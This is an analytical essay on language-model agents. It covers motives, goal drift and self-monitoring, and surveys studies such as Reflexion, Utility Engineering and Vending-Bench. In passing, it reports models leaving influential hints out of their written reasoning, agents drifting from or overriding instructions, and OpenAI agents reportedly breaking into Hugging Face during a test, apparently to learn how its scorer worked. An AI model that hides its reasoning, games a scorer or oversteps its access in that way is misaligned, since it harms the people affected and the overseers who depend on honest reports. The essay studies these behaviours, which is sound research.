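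*ReAct* (2022), by Shunyu Yao and colleagues, gave early evidence that writing thoughts helps an agent act. They prompted a model to alternate between writing thoughts and taking actions, and tested it on tasks such as finding and moving objects in a text-based simulation of a house. With the best of several prompts, the model completed 71% of these household tasks when it wrote thoughts and 45% when it only produced actions.

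That result doesn't show that the thoughts describe everything that influenced the model. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model mentioned the hint in its written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

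Lindsey and colleagues found a similar gap in arithmetic. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one internal path estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the units and carrying the 1. This shows that a model can fluently describe a process it did not use, but because the explanation came after the answer, it is weaker evidence about reasoning that a model writes beforehand.

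Tamera Lanham and colleagues found in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) that whether the written reasoning is the deliberation or a report of it depends on the task. They cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and observed whether its final answer changed. On some tasks it often did, so the model was using the text to reach its answer. On others the answer hardly ever changed, and the model seems to have needed little of what it had written. Models may have left hints out of their written reasoning so often because a hint in a multiple-choice question is easy to use without writing anything down. A long calculation is harder to do without writing, because the later steps need the earlier results.

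All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and the proportions may be quite different in newer ones. Outsiders would have trouble checking this. According to Bolin, Codex receives a readable summary of the model's reasoning, along with an encrypted item that OpenAI's server can decrypt. A developer who wants to know whether the agent compared two plans can therefore read only the summary, and the reasoning it summarizes may have been incomplete. Even the company that trained the model has to infer much of how it works from experiments.

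### From hand-built loops to trained models

Much of today's design comes from three works of 2022 and 2023. *ReAct* supplied the loop, but every prompt had to include examples of the format. Developers now train models to produce reasoning and tool calls as separate items that a scaffold can recognise, so the examples are no longer necessary.

*Generative Agents* (Park and colleagues, 2023) had more architecture around the model. It put 25 characters in a small simulated town and gave each one a growing record of what it had observed. The scaffold selected what a character should remember at a given moment by scoring the stored items for recency, importance and relevance. The characters drew up a rough plan for the day and then filled in the details. As they noticed things, the model's output determined whether they should continue with the plan or react.

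That last step uses a lot of computation to handle interruptions. The characters had nothing like Sloman's crude attention filter in front of the model, and the model also rated the importance of each memory. This worked because the simulated world could wait for the model to reply.

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers and colleagues, 2023) proposed CoALA, a framework for describing language-model agents. Like the CogAff schema, CoALA classifies designs and is not itself a program. It separates working memory from long-term memories of events, facts and skills. It also separates internal actions, such as reasoning and retrieving a memory, from actions on the outside world. In each decision cycle, an agent proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out.

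CoALA's cycle includes the comparison that Sloman required for deliberation, and its types of memory still describe Claude Code fairly well. The conversation is the working memory. The agent also keeps transcripts of past sessions and a file of notes, and the scaffold loads the first part of that file at the start of each new session. But current agents differ from CoALA's model in two ways. Proposing, evaluating and selecting may all take place inside one model call, where the scaffold cannot tell them apart. An agent with background sub-agents and scheduled wake-ups may also run several cycles at once, and CoALA's single cycle gives little guidance on how they should interrupt one another.

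### How far the old designs still apply

Botti is right about many of the functions. Current agents combine quick, rule-based responses with slower planning, and their developers face old problems, such as when to abandon a plan and how to divide work among agents. He also accepts that language models add something new, since an agent with a fixed library of plans could not break an arbitrary instruction into steps.

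His claim is weaker as a description of mechanisms. Some 3T robots worked well without a planner, but without its model, Claude Code's hooks and timers would have nothing to check or wake, and no part of the agent could fix a test. Claude Code's reactive parts mostly permit, block or schedule what the model does, whereas those in 3T could pursue a task themselves.

Using one model for several roles makes an agent simpler to build, and improving the model may improve every role at once. A weakness in the model can also affect every role. If the model misreads what a test is for, it may plan the wrong repair, make it competently and then approve the result. Anthropic recommends having a second agent review code because that agent starts without the first agent's reasoning. This removes one source of shared error, but two runs of the same model may still misread the test in the same way.

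Some designers still keep the roles separate. Hadjiliasi and Nisiotis (2026), in *CEAA*, propose an architecture for characters in virtual worlds that has separate components for sensing, memory, reasoning, planning and action. It also has three layers, but they are the environment, a shared store of knowledge and the agent.

The lack of a fast, independent lower layer does less harm in programming than it would in a hospital corridor, because code usually doesn't change while the model thinks. If it does change, the scaffold provides a simple check, since the model must quote the exact passage it wants to replace and the edit fails if that passage is no longer there. The early planning robots that Gat described had no such check. An agent that runs a live service faces a harder problem, because a fault can spread to other machines during a single model call. It would have more use for a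 layer that can act sensibly before the thinking is finished, like the one beneath 3T's planner.

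## Can a language-model agent generate its own motives?

The coding agent that repaired auth.ts got one goal from its user, to fix the failing tests, and worked out for itself that it should read and edit the code. In a longer job, goals can come from other places too. A timer may wake the agent to check for colleagues' comments, or the agent may read a note in a file saying that passwords must not be stored there. The agent may also protect customers' data without being asked, because its developer trained it to be careful with such data.

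The table compares these sources with the definition of a motive generator, a mechanism in the agent that produces or reactivates motives when certain conditions hold.

| Source of the goal | Example | Is it a motive generator? |
|---|---|---|
| User instruction | "Fix the failing tests" | No, because the user produces the goal outside the agent |
| Derived goal | Read the code behind the tests | No, because it is a product of planning and serves another goal |
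| Scheduled trigger | Check for comments every hour | Yes, but it only brings back a goal that already exists |
| Text met during the task | A note against storing passwords | No, because something in the agent must turn the text into a goal |
| Disposition from training | Protect customers' data without a request | Possibly, and this is the disputed case |

The timer meets the definition most easily, which shows how little the definition requires. Like the hospital robot's low-battery rule, it gives the agent a goal when a condition is met, without a planner having to derive that goal first. But someone specified the goal in advance, much as Robo-CAMAL's designers wrote the list of goals it could revive. If the model set the timer itself as part of the user's task, the check is a derived goal with a delay.

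A user's request, such as a request to fix some tests, is only text until something in the agent adopts it as a goal. A model that has learned only to predict text may respond to a request by writing more requests. Further training makes the model act on the request instead, and there are two ways to describe the result. The model may have a general motive to help the user, from which it derives the goal of fixing the tests. Or training may have linked requests directly to goals, with no general motive. In that case, fixing the tests is a top-level motive for the agent, even though the user chose it.

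### Beaudoin's household robot

In *Why You Can't Say AI Is—or Is Not—Intelligent*, Luc Beaudoin credits many current AI systems with breaking tasks into steps, using tools, checking their progress and recovering from failures. But he thinks deriving goals from a prompt differs in kind from generating top-level motives, weighing them against the agent's other goals and standards, and regulating them over time. He calls this difference one of the most important discontinuities in the space of possible minds.

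Beaudoin's example is a household robot that is vacuuming when it detects that its owner has collapsed. The robot stops vacuuming and generates a motive to summon medical help. In another version, it detects an intruder and generates a motive to protect its owner. Beaudoin says these are new top-level motives, not subgoals of vacuuming.

He is right that calling an ambulance doesn't help with the vacuuming, but the call could still serve another goal that the robot already had. Three different robots could make the same call. One has a stored goal of keeping its owner safe and works out that it should call an ambulance. Another has a fall detector that adds "summon help" directly to its list of goals. A language model controls the third, and its prompt mentions only vacuuming. When the model receives a description of the scene, it requests a call to the emergency services.

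The robot with the stored goal has derived a new goal, whereas the robot with the fall detector has generated a top-level motive. The fall detector is the simplest of the three designs, which suggests that generating motives is not the more advanced ability. Beaudoin's distinction therefore depends heavily on weighing and regulating motives. A robot that called an ambulance whenever someone lay down on the sofa would generate many top-level motives but manage them badly.

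The robot with the language model is the hard case. If its prompt told it to be helpful to the household, the call might result from that instruction. Without that instruction, the call must depend on what the model learned in training, which could be a general motive to help or a more specific tendency to respond to people in danger.

Beaudoin also has the robot generate the motive asynchronously, while it is doing something else. A language model can generate a motive only when the scaffold calls it. If the scaffold sends the model a new image every five seconds, the delay hardly matters. If it calls the model only when the robot finishes a room, the robot may vacuum around its owner for ten minutes first. A designer could fix this without changing the model.

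### Training as a source of generators

Sloman's account of architecture-based motivation holds that a mechanism can produce a motive without calculating any benefit. This is a good argument that language models already have motive generators. Training may have rewarded a model for responding well to emergencies, but the finished model need not estimate any reward when it reads that someone has collapsed. If reading this reliably leads the model to adopt the goal of getting help, the model seems to have a motive generator of the kind Sloman described.

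Beaudoin's essay is compatible with this argument because it uses "motivator" to cover standards and attitudes as well as goals. A standard is a norm such as "keep promises", an attitude is a like or dislike, and either can generate goals. A model's tendency to protect private data works much like a standard. It might lead the agent to remove names from a file that the user only wanted it to sort.

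One objection is that a disposition, such as a tendency to seek help for injured people, describes a model's behaviour but not the mechanism behind it, and many mechanisms could produce the same behaviour. In Sloman's minimal design, the motive generator is a separate part. In a language model, the same network interprets the scene, adopts the goal and plans the call, so it is hard to identify the part that generated the motive.

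This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't rule generators out. In the experiment on rhyming couplets, a target operated inside a model that had no separate planner, and a generator could be equally hard to see from outside. Dispositions from training could therefore meet Sloman's definition, but researchers need evidence that particular ones do. They need separate evidence that an agent weighs and regulates its motives, as Beaudoin requires.

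### Agents without a task

The most direct way to look for an agent's own motives is to give it no task. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models three times each and told them in the prompt that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. The scaffold called each agent ten times in a row, and between calls it passed on a note the agent had written to itself. The agents could store memories and send messages to a human operator but couldn't act on anything else.

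All 18 agents found something to do. Seven carried out projects, four ran experiments on their own thinking, and seven wrote philosophy about their own nature. One agent, which used OpenAI's o3, chose to study ant colonies. It devised an algorithm in which "negative pheromones" act as a penalty, wrote a program to test it, and found four bugs by working through the code because it couldn't run it. An agent that used Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly predicted what it would do first in its next cycle.

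These agents produced particular goals that nobody had given them and kept pursuing them from one call to the next, so the study shows both persistence and a kind of generation. But the prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore. Studying ants is one way to follow that instruction, which would make it a derived goal. The operator also influenced some runs. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator replied that the aim was to see what an agent would investigate if it were free to choose. The agents resemble Dora, which also found particular goals within a general drive to explore.

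"Effectance" is Beaudoin's term for a tendency to generate top-level motives whose pursuit makes the agent more competent. An agent with this tendency should show it even when its prompt doesn't mention exploring, so the o3 agent's behavior when prompted to explore isn't enough to show that it has effectance.

The differences between models are more revealing, because every model had the same prompt. All three runs of GPT-5 and all three of o3 produced projects, while all three of Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophy. Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect the models' training data and design. However, he set most of the models to choose their words with little or no randomness, which makes similar runs less surprising. Even so, Grok 4 produced all three patterns with the randomness at zero. Szeider also gave the agents no competing demands, so the study doesn't show whether they could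 weigh a motive of their own against something more important.

### Goals that outlast their purpose

An agent might also acquire a new top-level motive by continuing to pursue an old goal after the reason for it has gone. A person who starts saving to buy a house may keep saving long after buying it. Some AI safety researchers use the term "intrinsification" for the process by which an AI system turns a means into a permanent aim.

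Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, looked for early signs of intrinsification in a simulated investment fund. They told agents using four models to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund, but to maximise profit first, until the fund reached a certain size. The agents had to detect when it had and then return to the original goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always switched its new investments back, even after 64 rounds of pursuing profit, whereas GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16. Agents generally did worse at selling stocks they already held than at choosing new ones.

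At least some of this drift, which looks like a means turning into an end, may be the agent repeating an earlier pattern. In another experiment, Arike and colleagues replaced the agent's own messages from the profit phase with random strings, which express no goal. The more of these strings the conversation contained, the worse the agent pursued its goal afterwards. Most agents drifted much less when the researchers filled the same space with a single repeated token, which suggests that length alone was not the cause. Most of the correlations behind the repetition explanation were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive.

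Newer models are much steadier. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, told models from 2025 to maximise profit and found almost no drift over 30 rounds, even under pressure from news and investor messages to change course. But when these models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted too. They had not abandoned the goal in their own earlier rounds, so they must have picked up the drift from the conversation, which means that drift can persist without a lasting motive inside the model.

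Menon and colleagues also let agents maximise profit for 15 rounds, then rewrote the original instructions to make minimising emissions the goal. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before answering usually switched goals. The standard version and Qwen3-235B kept pursuing profit after the instruction to do so was gone, although other messages still contained arguments for it. Their profit goal might now meet the definition of a top-level motive, since it served no other goal, but it would be odd to say that an agent had generated this motive when it had only failed to stop pursuing it.

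A derived goal can also become too strong while the original goal still applies. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a checking agent that puts too much weight on its own goal of admitting only answers beyond doubt, and so rejects answers that already satisfy the user's request. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face during a test seemed mainly motivated by learning how the test's scorer worked, which could have been a means to a better score or an aim in itself.

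### Choosing between motives

An agent with several motives also has to compare them. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) studied this by giving agents instructions that conflicted with values the models seem to have acquired in training. In one experiment, they used an instruction file to tell agents to make a payment service faster by relying on an earlier identity check, but included code comments with reasons to repeat the check before sensitive operations. Each agent handled 12 requests in each of ten runs. GPT-5 mini followed the instruction at first, but by the ninth request was breaking it in every run. When the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured speed, the same model hardly drifted from the instruction.

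Comments in favour of security changed the agent's behaviour but comments in favour of speed did not, so the model seems to give security more weight. This is evidence that the agent compares motives, but weaker evidence that it generates them, because the comments contained instructions for what to do.

An agent that broke the instruction without any comments would provide better evidence that it can generate its own motives. GPT-5 mini did this increasingly often in a related experiment, where it was instructed to write passwords into the code. But when Saebo and colleagues had another model look for deliberate violations, it did not find that the agent had planned these, so the agent may just have made mistakes.

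Even the response to the comments is ambiguous. The agent may have a separate motive to keep systems secure, or it may treat the comments as evidence of what its employer really wants and derive a new goal from that. In an experiment on privacy, outside auditors had objected to exposed personal data, according to one comment. A human programmer who read that comment would also have reason to doubt the original instruction, even without caring about privacy.

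Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured comparison more directly by having 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, including receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. If a model chose at random, a quarter of sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. For the largest models, the rate was below 1%. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, these models also gave their top-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

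Mazeika and colleagues concluded that large models have value systems that increasingly guide their decisions. Their main experiment is good evidence that the models can compare outcomes consistently. It doesn't show that the models generate motives, because the researchers supplied both outcomes in each comparison.

It is also unclear whether these preferences are motives, since a motive has to influence what the agent does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, confirmed that seven models had consistent preferences among outcomes, then offered those outcomes as prizes for good work. For example, a sponsor would save lives in a particular country if the model's essay won a competition. Other models, which judged the work without knowing about the prizes, preferred the work done for the higher-ranked prize 51% of the time, which is indistinguishable from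 chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Telling the models how important it was to do well improved the work in 25 of the 28, so they had been capable of better work.

This is strong evidence against assuming that a stated preference will drive behaviour. But the experiment measured the quality of writing, and a preference might still affect which action an agent chooses. Some values did affect quality. When the prize was funding for a harmful cause, the judges preferred the work to work done for no prize only about 40% of the time. There is therefore more reason to call an aversion to supporting harm a motive than to call a ranking of countries one.

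Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, questioned whether a model has a single ranking. They used a stricter test than counting cycles. If a model chooses A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, a single ranking with random errors implies that it will choose A over C at least 70% of the time. Seven open-weight models broke this rule more than random error would explain, and a mixture of several rankings often predicted their choices better. On moral dilemmas, predicting DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices took the equivalent of almost five rankings, while one was enough for Gemma 4 31B.

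Beaudoin and Sloman doubted that a person's concerns share a common scale, so several rankings in one agent would be consistent with their view. But each ranking is not necessarily a separate set of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B also needed about four rankings to compare the half-lives of atoms, a task with correct answers, so some of the mixture may come from different ways of guessing.

### How to tell the readings apart

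Several mechanisms could make the household robot call an ambulance, so seeing it call once would not show why it did. To find out, researchers would have to change the situation and see which changes stop the call.

If the scaffold resends the whole conversation each time it calls the model, researchers could start by replaying the moment of the collapse with one sentence removed from the prompt. Suppose the robot calls for help in 95 of 100 runs when its prompt includes an instruction to be helpful. If it calls for help in only 10 of 100 runs without that sentence, it was mostly following the instruction. If it still calls in 93, the motive probably comes from training.

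Researchers would then need to check whether a more general motive lies behind the call. A robot that derives all its goals from serving its owner has little reason to help a burglar who collapses in the hall. A robot with a generator that responds to people in danger would call an ambulance for him too. So would a robot with one very broad motive to help anybody, which makes these two robots harder to tell apart.

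One way to test whether a shared motive or a separate generator is responsible is to retrain a copy of the model to ignore people who collapse, and retrain another copy on something unrelated to check for side effects. If the first copy also became less careful about privacy and security, a shared motive would be the better explanation. If nothing else changed, the original model probably had a separate generator for emergencies. The coding experiments are weak evidence for separate generators. Claude Haiku 4.5 often broke an instruction under pressure to protect privacy, but rarely broke the one about identity checks. Anyone who proposes a single motive to be careful would have to explain that difference.

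Beaudoin would also want evidence that the robot regulates its motive. To test this, researchers could make the emergency line busy, give the robot another job and leave the collapse out of the scaffold's summary of the conversation. If the motive existed only in the missing text, the robot would carry on with the other job. If it saw its owner again, it might call as though for the first time. A robot that regulated its motives would keep its own record of the failed emergency call. It would try again sooner if her breathing got worse, and stop if she stood up and said she was fine. Szeider's agents kept their projects going over ten calls, but nothing urgent interrupted them.

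## Can a language-model agent monitor and redirect its own thinking?

To regulate its motives, an agent must be able to tell how its thinking is going. Suppose the coding agent edits the same line in auth.ts six times in a row and gets the same test failure each time. A second model or program could review its work and stop it. The scaffold could prompt the model to reread what it has written and look for the mistake. Or the model might detect from its internal states that it was making no progress, and change its approach without a prompt.

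Nolte and colleagues describe a human example of this internal monitoring. Someone with a word on the tip of her tongue may realise she won't remember it, stop trying, and describe what she means instead. She has monitored her memory, judged the search fruitless and redirected her thinking, which are the parts of meta-management. The table compares the three arrangements by the same standard.

| Arrangement | Monitoring | Evaluation | Control |
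|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reviewer | Reads the output, and sometimes the written reasoning | Uses the reviewer's own criteria | Works only if the scaffold acts on the verdict |
| Rereading | Covers whatever the model wrote down | Depends on the model that made the mistake | Changes the model's next steps |
| Internal self-monitoring | Detects some internal states, unreliably | Has little direct evidence | Is weak in most tests |

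### Does a reviewer belong to the agent?

If the agent consists of the model and its scaffold, a reviewer outside the model can be part of the agent. Sloman's designs support this reading because their self-observation subsystem is separate from the processes it observes. Nolte and colleagues take the "self" in metacognition to be a mind or computational system, as distinct from any body it has. A scaffold is software, so it can be part of such a system. The coding agent may therefore monitor itself even if its language model doesn't.

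The boundary of the agent is partly a matter of convention. A reviewer that the scaffold calls on every attempt and that has no other job naturally counts as part of the agent, while a colleague who reads the finished code the next morning does not. A security service that watches thousands of agents and can halt any of them is harder to classify.

What the reviewer examines matters more. If it only runs the tests, it will give a lucky guess and a well-reasoned repair the same verdict. To perform meta-management, it would have to notice that the agent had tried the same repair six times, and its verdict would have to change what the agent did next. A reviewer with the whole transcript could do this, but only for thinking that the model had written down.

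### Rereading its own text

An early design of this kind was *Reflexion*, by Shinn, Cassano and colleagues (2023). In a simulated household, the agent had to stop and reflect if it repeated an action and got the same result more than three times, or if it took more than 30 actions. It then wrote a note about what had gone wrong, and the scaffold added the note to the prompt for its next attempt. Over repeated attempts, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks.

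The simulation's feedback on whether the agent had succeeded turned out to matter. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models review their answers without outside feedback. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review, because the model changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse.

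This no longer describes the best models well. DeepSeek's report on its R1 models (2025) describes one trained mainly by rewarding correct final answers. During training, the model increasingly rechecked earlier steps in its written reasoning and tried other approaches, and its accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 15.6% to 71%. Rechecking can't explain the whole improvement, since the model also learned to reason at greater length. But the finished model needed no outside feedback while it worked on a problem, because it had already received feedback in training.

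Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models have less control over the content of their written reasoning than over their final answers (cited in Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026, *In-Context Neurofeedback*).

Researchers disagree about whether a model that rereads its own transcript is monitoring itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) does not count rereading as introspection, because anyone else could read the same text and draw the same conclusion. But Sloman wanted an agent to keep its self-descriptions in a lasting form that it could use for many purposes, and a transcript is such a form. So a model that notices circular reasoning in its transcript and changes course meets Sloman's standard for meta-management but not Lindsey's for introspection. This method is limited because written reasoning can omit what influenced the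 model.

### Detecting a planted concept

Lindsey tested for introspection by planting concepts in a model's activations, the numbers that make up its internal state. He recorded the activations as a model prepared to talk about a word such as "dust", then subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern that stood for dust. He told the model that he might inject a thought, added the pattern in some trials, and asked whether the model detected anything.

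A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then identified the thought correctly. If the model had mentioned the word first, it could have inferred the answer from its own output. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to detect one. The injections also didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" does not explain the result.

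In one failed trial, Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", and the model wrote that it detected nothing, then added that the ocean remained calm. The concept influenced the output without the model detecting it. A goal might also influence an agent undetected, in which case asking the agent what it is pursuing would not reveal that goal.

Detection also depended on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had detected the injection. Usually, nobody asks an agent even this general question while it is working.

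Another experiment tested whether models keep track of what they intended to say. Lindsey forced a model to answer a question with an unrelated word, "bread", then asked whether it had meant to. It normally said the word was an accident. But when he had also injected the concept of bread into its activations before the answer, the model accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for it. The model was therefore monitoring its earlier internal state, but the monitoring was easy to fool. Sloman suggested that a faulty monitor might treat an agent's own thoughts as coming from outside, whereas this model treated a word imposed from outside as its own.

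Lindsey tested control by telling models to write a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it, but most still represented it above the baseline when told not to. Offering a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as a direct instruction. These results show some control of internal states, but the models did not first have to detect a problem in their thinking. Lindsey notes that this kind of control may not need introspection.

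### What a model can report and hold in mind

A model may be unable to report most of what happens inside it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal states that a model is ready to put into words. For each token in the model's vocabulary, they estimated the activation pattern that makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later, on average across a thousand texts. They call the combinations of a few of these patterns the "J-space", and it accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations.

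Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, "soccer" was prominent in the J-space. When they replaced this pattern with the one for "rugby", the model answered "rugby". They then split the model's representations of many concepts into the part inside the J-space, typically 6–7% of the whole, and the rest. Swapping only the J-space part moved the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the rest.

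A model can also use information that it isn't ready to report. When it continued a story set in the past, it chose words in the right tense, but "past" did not appear in the J-space. The word did appear when the model was asked when the events took place. An agent might similarly use the fact that an earlier repair failed without having "I am repeating myself" in a form that it could report or reason about. This extrapolates from short texts to long tasks, but researchers could test it with the same method.

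Models have some control over the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. As the model copied the word "crookedly", its middle layers represented "nine" and then "seven", although neither number appeared in its output. Models represented a topic less when told to ignore it than when told to concentrate on it, but more than when nobody had mentioned it.

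The model also showed signs of evaluating its own state. After the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, "damn" sometimes appeared in the J-space when the model failed to suppress a thought. If the word registers that failure, the model is comparing its own state with an instruction, which goes beyond monitoring. This would be control only if it changed what the model did next.

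A training experiment provides better evidence that reportable states affect behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect, and its behaviour improved even without interruptions. Removing the new concepts from the J-space largely undid the improvement, so the model was using them as it acted. However, the researchers had chosen the principles, and the experiment does not show the model finding a fault in its own thinking.

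### Can models control activations without choosing the words?

*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapts neurofeedback, in which people watch a signal computed from their brain activity and learn to change it. The researchers gave models up to 256 sentences about moral or immoral conduct, each labelled 0 or 1 according to the model's own activations. With enough examples, the models could often predict the label of a new sentence. When told to imitate one of the labels, they could also shift their activations in the matching direction.

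The models did this much better when they wrote their own sentences than when the researchers supplied them. But they may not need to detect their activations to do this. If the sentences labelled 1 are mostly about kindness, a model can change its activations by writing about kindness. Similarly, people can make their mouths water by imagining a lemon, but this doesn't mean that they can detect what their salivary glands are doing. Lindsey adds that merely preparing to write about kindness could have the same effect, even if the researchers then replaced the model's words.

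*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) offers preliminary evidence that a model's reports of its internal state don't rely only on patterns in the example sentences, because changing that state also changed the reports. This is stronger evidence that a model can monitor its internal state than that it can control it.

Aoki and colleagues tested control more strictly by having four models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the model received a score from 0 to 100, computed from its activations by a rule it did not know, and tried to raise that score. In some sessions the rule rewarded activations associated with, for example, positive feeling, and in others it rewarded the opposite. A model with good control should have moved its activations in opposite directions under the two rules. In the sentiment tests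 at the middle layer, the activations became more positive under both rules, and also when the scores were random.

Overall, 45 of 120 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference in the right direction, but the differences were all small and came mostly from one dataset and one model. Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with fixed wording on ten open-weight models and found no control in seven and a small effect in the other three (*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*). Larger models may do better. A model may also have useful control over its reasoning even if it can't change an arbitrary internal signal, just as a person can change what they are thinking about without being able to control a chosen neuron.

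### Acting on uncertainty

Monitoring its own thinking is useful to an agent with a goal because the agent can change its plan in response. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested for this ability without asking models to describe themselves. In his Delegate Game, a model could answer a question or pass it to a teammate, with the goal of maximizing the team's correct answers.

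Suppose the model would answer 60% of the questions correctly and the teammate 70%. Passing every question to the teammate would score 70%. If the model could tell exactly which questions it would get wrong and passed only those, the team would score 60 + 0.7 × 40 = 88%, provided the teammate still answered 70% of them correctly.

The models Ackerman tested were a long way from this. He measured how closely a model's choice to answer or pass matched whether it had earlier got the question right, after allowing for visible signs of difficulty such as length and topic. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the highest value was 0.3, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Several models passed more often on questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised a team's score above what the better player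 would have achieved alone, by 5.4 points on one set and 8.6 on another.

Ackerman's Second Chance Game tested more direct control. He gave a model a question it had already answered, told it the answer was wrong, and asked for a different answer. The model couldn't see its earlier answer, so it had to work out what it would normally say and then say something else. The best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. For most of the models he could examine more closely, other strategies, such as adding randomness, might explain the changes. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were exceptions on both sets of multiple-choice questions.

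Newer models generally did better in both games, but all the models tested date from 2024 and 2025. The games also involve single questions, which give the agent little chance to get stuck. Longer tasks make it easier to study whether an agent can rescue a failing plan.

### When a vending business goes wrong

In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had agents run a simulated vending machine for months. Each agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, and had to order stock, set prices and keep the machine filled. In one run, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, and its attempts to restock the machine failed. The agent eventually declared the business closed. The simulation kept charging the daily fee, so the agent tried to report the charges to the FBI as a crime.

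An agent using o3-mini failed more simply. It began writing its tool calls as ordinary text, which the scaffold could not carry out, and kept doing so for over a thousand messages.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average earnings of the models tested in Vending-Bench, so its agents were capable of running the simulated vending business. Some runs still broke down, and Backlund and Petersson found no clear connection between these breakdowns and when the context window filled up. In one run, the Sonnet agent's first mistake was about a delivery, not its own thinking. Monitoring could have helped afterwards, when the agent's actions kept failing and it did not recheck the belief behind them.

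A counter like the one in *Reflexion* would probably have caught the o3-mini agent, because the agent kept making the same kind of failed move. The counter might have missed the Sonnet agent, whose complaints differed from one message to the next. A monitor would need to recognise that those messages all depended on the same mistaken belief, which a separate reviewer could do from the transcript.

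Later models have made much more money. Google reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro finished a simulated year of the benchmark's second version with about $5,500 on average, again starting from $500. The agents must have either avoided disasters or recovered from them, but we can't tell from the final balance which they did. A model that misreads fewer situations will earn more even if it is no better at detecting when it is stuck. To separate these abilities, researchers could plant the same false belief in every agent's notes, such as a delivery that never arrived, and measure how long each agent takes to correct it.

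### Are these loops perturbance?

The Sonnet agent's behaviour looks a little like perturbance, in which insistent motives keep capturing attention despite attempts to direct it elsewhere. The daily fee kept bringing the agent back to the same complaint, much as thoughts of the missing baby kept interrupting the nursemaid.

But the nursemaid was trying to do other work. The o3-mini agent repeated itself with no sign that a second motive was competing for its attention. The Sonnet agent had something like a motive to stop the charges, but it wasn't trying to think about anything else. This doesn't rule out perturbance, because perturbance is a tendency, but we would need evidence that the agent would fail if it tried to think about something else.

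A simpler explanation is that the model rereads earlier messages at every call, and a conversation full of complaints makes another complaint more likely. In the nursemaid, by contrast, generators keep reactivating the motive and the filter keeps letting it through. If deleting the old complaints ended the loop, there would be little reason to think a lasting motive had caused it.

In the experiments on ignoring a topic, unlike in these loops, the model is told to keep a topic out of its thinking, and the topic remains to some degree. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to how hard people find it not to think about a white bear. But the instruction itself names the topic, which may be why it remains, and a topic such as citrus fruit is not a motive.

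A proper test would give the vending agent an urgent order to fill, tell it to leave the fee alone until the next day, and remove earlier complaints from the conversation. Researchers could then look for the fee in the agent's actions and in its J-space while it worked on the order. If the fee kept returning and slowed the work, even though the text hadn't mentioned it again, the comparison with perturbance would be much stronger.
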